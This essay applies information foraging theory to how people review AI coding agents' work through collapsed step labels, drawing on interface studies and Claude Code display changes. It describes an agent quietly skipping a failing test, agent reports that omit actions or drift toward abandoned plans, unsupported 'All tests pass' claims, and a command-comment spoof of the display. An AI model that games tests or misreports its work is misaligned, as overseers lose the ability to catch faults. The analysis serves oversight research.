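# Information scent and why reviewers of AI agent runs stop at the top level of a summary

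## Collapsed summaries of agent runs and the theory of information foraging

Information scent is a person's estimate, from the cues in view, of how useful the material behind a link or label will be and how much effort it will take to get. Researchers at Xerox developed the idea in the 1990s to explain how people find their way through large collections of documents. It also applies to reviewing the work of an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out a task through a series of actions it chooses, such as searching the web or editing files. People who give an agent a task often check its work through a short list of one-line labels, each standing for a group of actions, and they must judge from the label whether to open it and see what the agent did.

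### Runs, logs and collapsed summaries

A run is everything an agent does between receiving an instruction and giving its final message. The log is the full record of the run, including every action and what it returned. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list what a person overseeing an agent would have to follow: the agent's written reasoning, the tools it selects and the inputs it passes to them, its plans, its exchanges with other components, and the content it produces. They argue that agents generate this material faster than people can meaningfully review it, and that reading the final output alone does not reliably catch an agent's errors. Their position paper gives no figure for how far reviewers fall behind, but the two claims explain why a designer would want something between the full log and the final output.

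A collapsed summary is a compromise of this kind. It shows each step of a run as a short label and hides the detail until the reviewer expands, or opens, the label. The top level is what the reviewer sees before expanding anything.

Microsoft Research's Magentic-UI, an open-source interface for studying how people work with agents, has a display of this sort. In the design described in *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the user types in a task and a lead agent, the Orchestrator, drafts a plan. Each step has a title, a line or so of details and the name of the agent that will carry it out. For a request to make a table of the latest papers on computer-using agents, the plan has two steps, finding the papers and then creating the file. Once the user has edited or accepted the plan, each step appears as a banner that holds its actions. The actions stay in view while the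 step is under way, and the interface collapses them once the step is complete, in order "to not overwhelm the UI". *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), which also tested how well people find errors with this display, reports that a summary of the actions remains in view. A user who wants to check the final answer can go back through the actions of each step or ask a follow-up question.

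The display therefore ends up collapsed. A reviewer who watches the run live sees the actions as they happen, but one who returns later sees only labels and has to expand them to see more.

Test figures from Mozannar and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how many events a label can cover. On WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on live websites, the median plan had two steps, and events typically came about five seconds apart. The median successful run lasted 114 seconds and the median unsuccessful one 237, so two labels covered roughly 23 events when the agent succeeded and 47 when it failed. If failed runs had plans no longer than successful ones, each label covered about twice as many events in the runs that most needed checking. These were short tasks, run with models from spring 2025. Mozannar and colleagues say agent tasks range from a few minutes to a few hours, and an agent that works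 for hours can leave many more events under each label.

### The payments example

A constructed example shows what a reviewer is up against. An agent receives the instruction to fix a rounding error in a payments program. It reports that it has finished, and its run appears as eight labels:

1. Read 14 files
2. Found the rounding error
3. Edited the payment module
4. Ran the tests
5. Updated tests
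6. Ran the tests again
7. Cleaned up
8. Committed the changes

The tests are small programs that run part of the software and compare the result with what its programmers expect. Committing changes records them in the project's history. From top to bottom, the list reads like an account of a competent repair in which the agent looked around, found the cause, changed the code, checked the change and saved it.

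Under "Updated tests", however, the agent has set a test that failed in the first round to be skipped, so the second round showed no failures. Every label in the list is true. The agent did update the tests and run them again. But a reviewer who saw the skipped test would send the work back, which makes it a fault: an action or result that the reviewer would have corrected or rejected on seeing it. The test may have failed because it still expected the old, wrongly rounded figure and needed rewriting, or the repair may have broken something else. The skipped test was the best evidence on that point.

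The reviewer can find all this out by expanding one of the eight labels. What in a label makes a reviewer expand it or stop at the top level?

### From food to information

The most developed account of such choices grew out of optimal foraging theory, which biologists and anthropologists use to explain feeding behavior by how well it fits the environment. Finding, catching and digesting food takes time and energy, so an animal does well to pass up some of the food it meets. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, a review for Canada's defence research agency, explains why the comparison with information holds. Food and information are both unevenly distributed and vary in value. Both take time and effort to obtain, and the seeker wants the most value for the least effort.

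In *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments*, Pirolli and Card (1995), working at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, compared looking for information to foraging for food. They likened searching a database to a wolf hunting prey, and setting up a filter to a spider building a web and letting the prey come. A reviewer who works down a collapsed summary is searching, while one who waits for the agent to ask for approval is relying on a filter. They argued that when information is abundant, the design problem is how to make the best use of a person's time, and that collecting more information does not solve it.

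Information foraging theory was worked out on a program called Scatter/Gather, which closely resembles a collapsed summary. Scatter/Gather sorted a large collection of documents into clusters, typically ten, and showed a few typical words and titles for each. The user picked the promising clusters, and the program pooled their documents and divided them into new clusters. This repeated until the user asked to see the document titles. Pirolli (1997), in *Computational Models of Information Scent-Following in a Very Large Browsable Text Collection*, noted that the program typically had to convey the sense of 100,000 documents in four lines of text. Users had to rely on those lines as a scent that might lead to what they wanted.

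*Information foraging* (Pirolli and Card, 1999), published in *Psychological Review*, sets out the full theory, with three kinds of model. Patch models describe how people divide their time when information comes in clusters, scent models describe how they judge the value of information from nearby cues, and diet models describe which items they pursue.

### Patch, scent and rate of gain

A patch is a place where what a forager is looking for is clustered, like a bush with berries or a shelf of books on one subject. Foraging theory divides a forager's time into time spent moving between patches and time spent feeding within them. In a collapsed summary, each step is a patch. The reviewer moves between patches by reading the next label, which takes a second or two, and feeds by expanding a step and working out what the agent did there. The time and effort this feeding takes is the inspection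 cost. The marginal value theorem gives the point at which a forager should leave a patch.

Rate of gain is what the forager obtains for each unit of time. Bryant, following the 1999 paper, writes it as the total gain divided by the sum of the two kinds of time. In averages, if a patch yields a gain g, takes a time b to reach and a time w to exploit, then

R = g / (b + w)

which is a rearranged form of what ecologists call Holling's disc equation. As b shrinks toward zero, R rises toward g / w, the profitability of the patch, and can rise no further. This limit matters for summaries. Suppose a reviewer opens every step, needs two seconds to read a label and needs a minute to understand what lies beneath. The reviewer's rate is then 60/62 of the limit, or about 97 percent. Shorter labels that the eye can take in even faster would gain almost nothing. Any real improvement has to come from opening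 steps that are likelier to hold something (a larger g) or from making an opened step quicker to understand (a smaller w).

What counts as gain depends on the task. In an example Bryant takes from Pirolli's later work, a shopper finds a product at one price, then uses a comparison site to find it cheaper elsewhere. The information is worth the price difference minus the effort of looking. Similarly, expanding "Updated tests" is worth the difference between accepting a payments program with a silenced test and sending it back, minus the minute it takes to look. Expanding "Read 14 files" probably won't change what the reviewer does, so it offers little beyond reassurance.

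But the reviewer does not know these values before opening the step and has to guess them, and this guess is called scent. *Cognitive Models for Web Design*, a discussion of such theories for designers, traces the idea to Furnas, who wrote in 1997 about the "residue" that an object on the screen holds of what lies behind it. It also gives the 2001 definition by Card and colleagues, in which scent is an imperfect perception of the value, cost or access path of a source. Since scent includes cost, a reviewer may leave a step labelled "Read 14 files" closed only because it looks tedious.

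The diet model also predicts how reviewers treat whole classes of label. In Pirolli and Card's account, an efficient forager ranks kinds of item by profitability and takes them from the top down, stopping when the next kind would lower the average rate of gain. The forager takes either every item of a kind or none, and how often it meets a poor kind doesn't affect that choice. Their example is junk mail, which a busy person ignores whether one piece arrives or fifty. On this model, a reviewer who regards "Ran the tests" and "Updated tests" as housekeeping would open none of these steps, however many the run contains.

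There is some evidence that people behave roughly this way. The 1995 paper is mostly mathematical analysis, and its measurements of how long each operation takes came from four Xerox researchers, including Pirolli and Card. In the user study that Pirolli drew on in 1997, people searched 742,833 documents for topics of three levels of difficulty. Experts had identified 56 relevant documents for the hard topics, 303 for the medium and 865 for the easy. Users selected fewer clusters when relevant documents were rarer, and a coarse diet model predicted the number they selected to within about 25 percent. Faults are rare in the run of a fairly reliable agent, so if the pattern carries over, a reviewer may leave most labels unopened without being lazy.

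### Searching and checking

It is less certain how far information foraging theory applies to reviewers, because they want different things from searchers. Scatter/Gather's users began with a paragraph describing their topic and could compare its words with those on the screen. The reviewer of the payments program has no such paragraph. The instruction mentions a rounding error, which makes the second and third labels seem more relevant than the fifth, and nobody has told the reviewer to look for a skipped test.

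Scatter/Gather also built its summaries from the most frequent words in a cluster and from the titles closest to the cluster's center. Such summaries suit a person who wants to know what the cluster is mainly about, but they would be a poor way to find the one document that did not belong there. A fault in an agent run is often that kind of exception, such as a single skipped test among a dozen ordinary edits. The military analysts Bryant discusses do work somewhat closer to the reviewer's, since he considers evidence that could disconfirm a hypothesis the most valuable kind they can find. But he proposes foraging theory as a framework for their work and does not test it on them.

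Gain also adds up differently for a reviewer than for a searcher. A searcher who collects 40 of 56 relevant documents has done most of the job, but a reviewer who examines seven sound steps and misses the faulty one has approved a faulty program. The theory's concepts of patch and scent, which describe how people choose when looking takes time and effort, therefore fit the reviewer well enough. Its standard of success fits less well, because a review can achieve the highest average rate of gain and still miss the fault.

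Pirolli and Card held that an optimality model describes what a well-adapted forager could do in a given environment. They did not claim that people compute the best course. They thought satisficing was a better hypothesis about how people behave, and credited the idea to a 1955 paper by Herbert Simon. Satisficing means accepting the first option that is good enough and searching no further. They added that it often amounts to optimizing locally, with limited time and imperfect knowledge. A reviewer of the payments run can satisfice without opening anything. Eight labels in a sensible order, with a second round of tests near the end, may already be good enough, in which case the reviewer never considers what "Updated tests" might cover.

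## How a short label signals what lies beneath it

To predict whether a reviewer will open a label, researchers usually score its scent by measuring how closely its words relate to the words of the reader's goal. This score reflects only the expected value of what lies beneath the label, so a model has to account separately for the effort of opening it.

### Spreading activation

Pirolli and Card took their measure from the psychology of memory. Reading the word "bread" makes "butter" easier to recall, and psychologists describe this as activation spreading from one idea to another along the links between them. In Pirolli and Card's theory, the reader holds the goal in mind as a set of words, and each word of a label passes some activation to them. The more activation the goal words receive, the stronger the label's scent. For a single goal word i,

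A_i = B_i + Σ_j W_j S_ji

A_i is the activation of goal word i, and B_i is its activation before the reader looks at the label. The sum runs over each word j in the label, where W_j is the attention the reader gives word j and S_ji is how strongly word j is associated with goal word i. The scent of the label is the total of A_i over all the goal words.

Modelers commonly estimate the association strengths by counting words in a large body of text:

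S_ji = ln [P(i | j) / P(i)]

P(i) is the share of all passages that contain word i, and P(i | j) is the share among passages that contain word j. Two unrelated words give a ratio of 1 and so a strength of zero. Suppose "rounding" appears in one passage in 10,000 overall, but in one in 500 of those that contain "payment". The ratio is 20 and the strength is ln 20, or about 3. The label "Edited the payment module" would therefore send some activation to the goal word "rounding" even though it doesn't contain that word.

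### Cosine similarity

Some later models compare whole phrases instead of pairs of words. Jin, Bai and Oulasvirta (2026), in *Modeling Trial-and-Error Navigation With a Sequential Decision Model of Information Scent*, compute scent from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a piece of text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Theirs have 384 numbers each. The scent of option i is

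ψ_i = (g · l_i) / (‖g‖ ‖l_i‖)

where g is the embedding of the goal and l_i is the embedding of the option's label. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. The double bars stand for the length of a list, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It equals 1 when they point the same way and is close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

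We can calculate similarity by hand if we use a simpler kind of list, in which each number counts one word. The instruction in the payments example was to fix a rounding error in a payments program, which has five words if we leave out small words such as "a" and "in". "Found the rounding error" has three, and two of them, "rounding" and "error", are also in the instruction. Its similarity to the instruction is therefore 2 / (√5 × √3), or about 0.52. "Updated tests" has no words in common with the instruction, so its similarity is 0.

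Unlike a plain word count, a real embedding would treat "payment" and "payments" as nearly the same word. It would probably also give "Updated tests" a similarity score somewhat above zero, because people who fix programs often update tests. But the two labels would very likely stay in the same order. A reviewer guided by similarity to the instruction would open "Found the rounding error" first, even though the skipped test is under "Updated tests".

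People's judgments of relevance vary over time, so Jin and colleagues add random noise to each scent value. Theory does not determine the amount of noise, and they suggest a standard deviation between 0.01 and 0.1. At 0.1, a person comparing two labels whose true scents differ by 0.05 would rank them in the wrong order about 36 percent of the time. At 0.01, this would almost never happen. Neither amount matters much when the gap is 0.52. If this measure is right, the label "Updated tests" has hardly any scent, so a reviewer who passes over it has not misjudged its scent.

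### Residue

A person can follow scent only if it is available wherever they are. *Effective View Navigation* (Furnas, 1997) works out what this requires. It describes someone moving through a large structure of linked items, such as a website or a library catalogue, who at each point compares a target with the labels in view and follows the best match. The items that a link efficiently leads to are its "to-set". The navigator cannot see the to-set, so must infer it from the label. A label is misleading for a given target if the target seems to be in the to-set but is not.

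A target has residue at a link if the label would lead someone looking for that target to follow the link. The residue is good if following the link would also be the right choice. Furnas also called residue "scent". He showed that a navigator is certain to find the shortest path to every target only if every item has good residue at every other item. This is very hard to achieve. In principle, anyone who adds a page to the web would have to leave a trace of it on every existing page.

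Listing everything each link leads to would meet the requirement, but it would take on the order of n² entries for n items, and labels have to be small. Each label must therefore describe many things at once. Furnas gave the example of looking for cats in a biological classification. The path runs through Animal, Vertebrate and Mammal, and someone who knows a little about cats can choose correctly at each point. Thousands of species share the word "Vertebrate" as their residue. He thought a highway sign was a better model for such a label than a name tag, since a sign should indicate both the next stop and what lies along the whole road.

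Similarity between neighboring items is no substitute for a label that signals what lies beneath it. Furnas considered a navigator who always moves to the neighboring item most like the target. This works for colors, where each move can bring the navigator a little closer to the target shade. He expected it to fail on the web in general, where a page may resemble its neighbors in small ways but give no indication of what lies beyond them.

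A collapsed summary is much smaller than the web, and a reviewer who opens the wrong step can close it and try another. A review therefore doesn't need Furnas's strict conditions, under which the navigator never errs and remembers nothing. His point about paths still matters when summaries are nested. If a display has three levels and the label at each level independently has a 90 percent chance of showing a sign of a given fault, all three labels on the path to the fault will show one only about 73 percent of the time. Otherwise, the reviewer meets at least one label with no sign of the fault and has little reason to go further.

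His conditions require that, at each point, at least one label leads the seeker in the right direction and none leads them in a wrong one. A label does not have to mention everything in its to-set. By this standard, "Updated tests" is a good label for someone who wonders whether the agent disabled a test, because they would correctly open it before any of the other seven.

### Defects in labels

Marilyn Blackmon and colleagues turned these ideas into a way of checking labels on web pages, called the Cognitive Walkthrough for the Web. An analyst writes down what a user wants to find and measures how closely each heading and link on a page relates to that goal. The analyst then looks for labels that are likely to cause trouble. The correct link may use unfamiliar words or relate only weakly to the goal, and wrong headings and links may seem related enough to draw users away from the correct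 one.

The payments summary can have all these defects. "Committed the changes" means little to someone who has never used version control. "Cleaned up" is weakly related to almost any question a reviewer might have. "Updated tests" and "Ran the tests again" both seem relevant to a reviewer who wants to know whether the tests were sound, so the reviewer may open the second and find a clean set of results.

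Jin and colleagues describe the Cognitive Walkthrough for the Web as one of a group of models that predict which link people will choose or how many clicks they will need. These models assume that people see every option on the page and choose the one with the strongest scent. Other models simulate the order in which people read and choose links. A reviewer can easily see all of eight labels, so it is safer to assume that people see every option here than on a crowded web page. The walkthrough also requires the analyst to write down what the user is looking for, and this requirement is harder to meet.

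### The hyperbolic tree experiment

Pirolli, Card and Van Der Wege (2001) tested how scent affects people using the hyperbolic tree browser, a display with many labels. It draws a hierarchy with the branch of interest large and the rest shrunk toward the edges, so people can see far more of the hierarchy at once than in an ordinary file browser. People reached their goals faster in the hyperbolic tree when scent was strong, but searched the crowded parts of the display less efficiently when scent was weak or absent.

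The team published a fuller study in 2003. Lam and Munzner (2007) describe its design in *A Study-Based Guide to Multiple Visual Information Resolution Interface Designs*, a review of 19 studies of displays that show information at more than one level of detail. Participants used either the hyperbolic tree or Microsoft's file browser to explore a four-level hierarchy of 1,436 items. In some tasks they retrieved information, in simple and complex versions, and in others they compared items in the same part of the tree or across it. The experimenters also scored the tasks for the accuracy of their scent.

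Neither the hyperbolic tree nor the file browser was faster over all the tasks together. In their review, Lam and Munzner list the hyperbolic tree as significantly faster on tasks with strong scent and the file browser as significantly faster on tasks with weak scent. The experimenters called this reversal marginal and reported it for the retrieval tasks, so it is weaker evidence than the review implies. A second experiment, on retrieval alone, helped explain the pattern. People using the hyperbolic tree examined more items and examined them faster, but when scent was weak their eyes followed shorter paths through the crowded regions.

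How much of this applies to agent runs depends partly on their length, since eight labels do not crowd a screen but the hundreds from an overnight run might. The participants also had something definite to find or compare in every task. A reviewer with no particular suspicion has less to guide them than the participants had even in the weak-scent tasks, where the compressed display seemed to lose its advantage.

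Two other experiments in the review concern what a compressed view must contain to be useful. Lam and Munzner ran one of them with Robert Kincaid. Participants worked with 140 line graphs of 800 points each. The compressed view showed each graph as a thin strip whose colors represented the height of the line, and clicking on a strip opened the full graph. People found the highest point faster with the strips than with a display that showed every graph in full. The strips were not significantly faster for finding the graph with the most peaks or for matching all or part of a graph. The compressed view was faster only when people could identify the target in the strip.

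Baudisch and colleagues found something similar with web browsers that shrank a page but kept the search terms readable. The shrunken views helped people who only had to check whether a page contained all four terms, but not people who had to read the text around a term to find out how often the page mentioned a particular person. Similarly, the reviewer of the payments run can learn from "Updated tests" that the agent touched the tests, but has to read what is under the label to learn what the agent did to them.

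### Looking for a fault that nobody has named

Every measure described so far begins with a goal that a person can put into words, but a reviewer checking for faults has no such goal. The obvious substitute is the instruction the agent received. It leads the reviewer to the steps most relevant to the task, which are worth checking because a mistake in the payment module could be the most serious fault in the run. But an agent can also do damage in steps that have little to do with its instruction, such as deleting a file while cleaning up or changing a setting so that a program will run. The labels for these steps will score low, although they are often the steps a reviewer would most want to know about.

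Using "errors" as the goal works no better. The closest match among the eight labels is "Found the rounding error", the step in which the agent located a mistake that was there before it started. When a label mentions a fault, it is often one the agent was asked to deal with, and a reviewer can't use similarity to tell these faults from ones the agent introduced.

Furnas showed that nobody can efficiently label a collection of completely unrelated things, because no description of a group of them is shorter than a list. Faults in agent runs are somewhat easier to label, since many fall into familiar types. But a skipped test, a deleted file and an invented figure have little in common except that the reviewer would reject them. The label "Faults" could cover them all, as "Vertebrate" covers cats and trout, but whoever wrote it would first have to recognize the faults.

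Searching and reviewing differ only in degree. Programmers who have seen an agent skip a test may ask about it the next time, and a team can write down a list of such questions. Each question turns part of the review into an ordinary search. For a reviewer who asks "Did the agent disable any tests?", the label "Updated tests" has a strong scent, and the theory applies much as it does on the web. For faults that no one thought to ask about, the reviewer still needs a label that looks suspicious by itself.

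### Diagnosticity

The measure that fits this need is diagnosticity: how many times likelier a label is when its step contains a fault than when it does not. Writing D for diagnosticity,

D = P(label | fault) / P(label | no fault)

D is the probability that a step with a fault has this label, divided by the same probability for a step without a fault. The label is evidence of a fault if D is above 1, evidence against one if D is below 1, and no evidence either way if D is 1.

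Suppose someone examined 1,100 steps in which agents had changed tests and found a fault in 100 of them. The counts here are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Label | Of 100 steps with a fault | Of 1,000 steps without one | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated tests | 60 | 600 | 1 |
| Skipped 1 failing test | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Added 3 tests | 5 | 250 | 0.2 |

"Updated tests" appears on most of the faulty steps in this table, but it does not help the reviewer identify them because it appears on the same share of sound steps. An agent may update a test because the expected figure was wrong or because the test was blocking its progress, and the label fits both cases equally well. "Skipped 1 failing test" is 20 times as likely to appear on a faulty step as on a sound one, but it does not prove a fault, since a team may have agreed to skip a test that fails at random. How strongly the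 reviewer should react also depends on how common faults are and how long the step would take to check.

Neither "Skipped 1 failing test" nor "Updated tests" shares a word with the instruction "fix a rounding error in a payments program", so both score 0 for similarity on the word count. Jin and colleagues use "diagnosticity" loosely as another name for scent. This does little harm in web search, where a label that resembles the goal is usually also good evidence that the goal lies behind it. But the labels a reviewer sees can resemble the task without being evidence of a fault, and vice versa.

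Diagnosticity is nevertheless mathematically close to the older theory. The ratio inside the association strength, P(i | j) / P(i), equals P(j | i) / P(j), so it also measures how much more common a label word is in passages that contain the goal word than in passages generally. If we replace the goal word with "this step contains a fault" and the label word with the whole label, the ratio becomes P(label | fault) / P(label), which approaches diagnosticity as faults become rarer. The idea that a label is evidence for something out of view therefore still applies to reviewers, though they need evidence of a fault rather than the evidence of a topic that searchers need.

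How diagnostic a label is depends on how the agent writes its labels as well as on the words in them. If one agent writes "Updated tests" after any change to a test, the label is uninformative. If another agent always writes "Skipped 1 failing test" when it skips one, "Updated tests" is mildly reassuring in its runs, because it rules out a skipped failing test. A reviewer who has just switched from one agent to the other cannot tell from the summary that the same label deserves a different reaction.

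The reader also has to understand the label. Programmers who use a common Python testing tool would recognize "Marked 1 test xfail" as a sign that the agent had told the tool to expect a failure. Other readers may skip this jargon as they would skip an unfamiliar link on a website. For them, the label can have almost no scent even if its diagnosticity is high. A reviewer can act on a label only if it is more likely to appear when there is a fault and the reviewer knows this.

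An informative label can be short. "Skipped 1 failing test" has 22 characters, counting spaces, and "Updated tests" has 13. The extra nine characters would fit on almost any screen, so lack of space is unlikely to explain the vaguer label.

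## What the labels on agents' steps say and leave out

How informative a label can be depends partly on what writes it and when. The display's software can fill in a template with a tool's name and a count. The agent can describe a step before carrying it out, or a language model, usually the agent itself, can summarize it afterwards.

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used all three methods. It runs mainly in a terminal, a text-only window, so its designers have had to decide what to show in very little space.

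### Templates, advance labels and summaries

Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026), the release notes for Claude Code, describes a template label introduced in March 2026. Agents often look things up through an MCP server, a program that connects them to an outside service such as a database. Claude Code now collapses these lookups into one line, "Queried" followed by the server's name, which the user can expand with Ctrl+O. The software writes the line from its own record of the calls, so the agent can't embellish it. But the line is the same whether the server returned the right record, the wrong one or nothing. Templates can also have bugs. In February, Anthropic fixed a counter that overstated how many tools an agent had used, and a line count that was always 1 on Windows.

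An advance label is one the agent writes before it acts. When Claude Code divides its work into tasks, it gives each task a subject, which the display can show while the work is under way. The step titles in Magentic-UI are also advance labels, because the Orchestrator writes them as part of the plan. A comment in a command, which the computer ignores, can serve as an advance label too. Until April 2026, it seems, Claude Code's transcript could show a comment on the first line of a long command in place of the rest, so a command that deleted the tests could have appeared as "Run the tests". Anthropic then began to show these commands in full, and described the change as closing a way to spoof the display.

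A summary can include what happened, which a bare count or a label written in advance cannot. But a language model selects what goes into it, and may leave out the important part or get it wrong. In April 2026, Claude Code gained a recap for users who return to a session after a break. It also has a focus mode, in which the user sees only the agent's final message, so the agent writes a more self-contained summary. Release notes from Anthropic (2026) show that in November Claude Code was still producing progress summaries for subagents, the helpers to which a main agent assigns parts of a task.

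The fifth step of the payments run, where the agent set a failing test to be skipped, could get a different label from each method. A template might produce "Edited 1 file". A label the agent wrote before acting might be "Fix the failing test". A summary could be "Skipped 1 failing test" or "Resolved the test failure", and only the first of these two would alert the reviewer.

### Why an advance label cannot contain a result

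An agent writes the label "Run the tests" before it runs them, so the label is the same whether they pass, fail or crash. For a fault that lies only in the result, the label's diagnosticity is therefore 1, and it gives the reviewer no evidence either way. Changing it to "Ran the tests" afterwards adds only that the command finished. In the payments run, the fourth and sixth labels are almost identical, although a test failed in the first round of tests and none failed in the second.

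A label written before a step can still expose a bad intention. If the agent writes "Skip the failing test", a reviewer who is watching can object before the agent does so. Such labels are therefore more useful for approving a plan than for checking finished work.

Labels taken from an agent's plan also become inaccurate when the agent changes course. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared what programming agents said they would do with what they did. In the 2,646 sessions where this comparison was possible, agents abandoned an average of 27.7 percent of their planned steps. If a display keeps the plan's wording as its labels, some labels will describe work that the agent did differently or never did.

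The software can partly fix this by adding the result to the label once it is known, as in "Run the tests: 1 failed, 211 passed". The added words come from a template, so their accuracy and completeness depend on how the software parses the output. In the payments run, a template that counted failures but not skipped tests would have added "0 failed" to the label for the second round.

### The file names in Claude Code

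In early 2026, version 2.1.20 of Claude Code made its labels for the agent's steps vaguer. According to a comparison by Tessl, a company that makes software for managing agents' skills, earlier versions listed each file the agent read, such as package.json or README.md, with the number of lines read. The new version merged these entries into a line such as "Read 3 files" and showed the file names only when the user pressed Ctrl+O. Searches appeared as "Searched for 1 pattern". A blogger called Yoshi objected in a post titled "Claude Code is Being Dumbed Down", which programmers discussed at length on the forum Hacker News in February.

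Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, posting as bcherny, defended the change, and developers replied by explaining how they had used the names. Most had used them to catch mistakes early. One often saw from the names that the agent lacked context, and interrupted to supply it before the agent wasted effort. A chief technology officer worked on a large body of business software in which files containing the word "payment" might belong to different parts of the business, and the agent went to the wrong part at least once a day. This developer wanted to see the names for the first three seconds, and would switch to another task once the agent was looking in the right place. Another pressed Escape on seeing signs that the agent had lost some information and was about to search a whole directory tree for it.

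A count was no use for any of this. One developer asked Cherny whether the number of files could ever show that the agent was on the right track. The count may help in a few cases, such as when an agent reads one file for a change that should affect ten. But in most cases the label "Read 3 files" is the same whether the agent has read the right files or the wrong ones.

Boris Cherny also heard from a screen reader user who runs the technology side of an accessibility company. A screen reader speaks text aloud in order, so its user can't skim past the parts they don't need. This person got too little information from the collapsed line and had to listen to far too much in the more detailed display. The file names had given them a usable amount of detail between the two.

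Cherny's main argument was that runs had become much longer. When Anthropic released Claude Code, he wrote, the model could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong. About a year later, a newer model often ran for minutes, hours or days, and users complained that the output was overwhelming. Terminals made this worse because they have little room and a single font size, and some are slow to draw text. His team had used the new display internally for over a month, and he said most users preferred it, though he accepted that it had failed some. He expected that more capable models might justify hiding more, but did not think models were capable enough yet.

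It is hard to judge from the discussion how many users were affected. People who post in such a thread are more likely than most to be unhappy, and Cherny gave no figures for the users who preferred the change. One commenter did not want more detail and would have been happy to hide all the code and see only plans, decisions and summaries.

Saving space does not fully explain why the label gives only a count, however. *Show File in Collapsed Read*, a third-party modification to Claude Code, puts the names back on the same line, as in "Read 3 files (src/foo.ts, src/bar.ts, src/baz.ts)". At 49 characters, that line fits easily in a terminal 80 characters wide. For more than three files, the modification shows the last name and the number of others. According to the modification's documentation, Claude Code had already extracted the names and displayed them during the step, then discarded them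 when the line collapsed.

Real file paths can be much longer than these, and a display has to shorten them. Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, reported missing file names as a bug in January 2026. In the forum thread *In 2.3 the "Read" tool calls are missing filename in chat*, one user suspected that the paths were too long to display. Cursor's support staff instead suspected an MCP server that was making many calls.

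Anthropic brought the names back in two places. First, it changed the verbose mode setting to show file paths, while users had to press Ctrl+O to see the agent's reasoning and other details. Many developers in the thread rejected this change because they remembered verbose mode showing too much text, and bcherny eventually agreed that the team should probably have renamed it. Second, a February 17 release showed the current file or search pattern beneath the collapsed line while the agent was working on that group.

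The second change gives the chief technology officer those first three seconds. It helps less when someone reviews the run an hour later, because the hint appears only while the step is active. The developers in the thread were mostly steering live runs, so their posts are not evidence that file names help people find faults in finished ones. Still, a reviewer of the payments run would have a good reason to look further if they saw that the agent had read 14 files from the wrong payment system, and the label "Read 14 files" doesn't tell them which system the files came from.

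### How much of the log a final report covers

Summaries could in principle avoid the weaknesses of both templates and advance labels. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined the agent's final message, which is the summary users see most often. They used a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with programming agents on their own projects. Claude Code was the agent in 83 percent of the sessions. The logs contain 355,942 tool calls, which are actions such as running a command or editing a file.

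A language model broke each final message into separate claims. Matching rules and the same model then linked each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim) / (all actions in the log)

Across the 5,115 sessions that had both a report and a log, the report referred to an average of 9.4 percent of the agent's actions, or about one in eleven.

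This figure understates how much the reports cover. Each claim can match only one action, so a report with the median four claims can cover at most about 7 percent of a session with the median 59 actions. A claim like "Renamed the function in all 20 files" would count as a reference to one edit. The comparison also checks only the last message against the actions of the whole session. If a developer made several requests, that message may reasonably describe only the work on the final one.

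Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured recoverability, or how much of the log a reader could reconstruct from the report. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to list the actions the report implied, using six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They compared this list with the log using F1, a score that combines the share of listed actions that were correct with the share of logged actions that were listed. The mean score was 0.20 and the median 0.14, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

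Length also limits this score. In a session with 59 actions, a reader who correctly lists only four gets an F1 of 2 × 4 / (4 + 59), or about 0.13. No human readers took part, but an experienced programmer who was free to guess might do better, because the model was instructed not to add actions that a competent agent would probably have taken.

Reports were about equally thin whether or not the work needed correcting. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. Developers also rewrite sound code, so such edits are an imperfect sign of a fault. But the small difference suggests that a reviewer can't tell from how much a report leaves out whether the work needs correcting.

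### Drift toward the abandoned plan

When an agent departs from its plan, its report could follow either the plan or the log. To find out which, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of the six action types and calculated what they call repair:

repair = LCS(report, plan) / |report| − LCS(report, log) / |report|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences, with gaps allowed. |report| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read some files, write a change and run the tests, but stops after writing the change. If its report implies that it did all three, the first term is 3/3 and the second is 2/3, so repair is 1/3. A positive value means the report fits the plan better than it fits the log.

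Reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. Across the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a report, the median repair score was exactly zero, and 38.7 percent of scores were positive. But repair rose as agents departed further from their plans (rank correlation 0.55). Reports tended to fit the log better when agents followed their plans exactly, but tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work when agents had departed furthest. Controlling for the lengths of the three sequences barely changed the relationship.

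The measure is coarse because a report with four claims allows only a few possible values. It also compares types of action without checking whether the details are true. The data don't show what causes the drift. Training may favor coherent stories, or the agent may use its plan as an outline for the summary.

An agent may also be right to depart from its plan, for example after learning something from the code. In this study, the size of the departure did not predict whether the developer later altered the agent's work. Still, the drift means that a reviewer who wants to know whether the agent changed course should not rely on the agent's own account.

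### "All tests pass"

Some reports contained claims that nothing in the log supported. In one final message, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but it had only searched the test files for text and had not run any tests. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to a remote copy of the project, but the log showed only edits and a status check. In a third, the agent reported a new pull request (a proposal to merge changes into a project), but it had only looked at existing records and files. Other claims included precise numbers, such as 39 modified files, that nobody could confirm from the log.

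Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich noticed that unsupported claims often stated an outcome without the action that would have produced it. They do not call these claims lies, because the agent may have "believed" it had reached the state it described. Either way, "All tests pass" gives a reviewer a reason to stop checking, and it appeared in a report on a session where checking was most needed.

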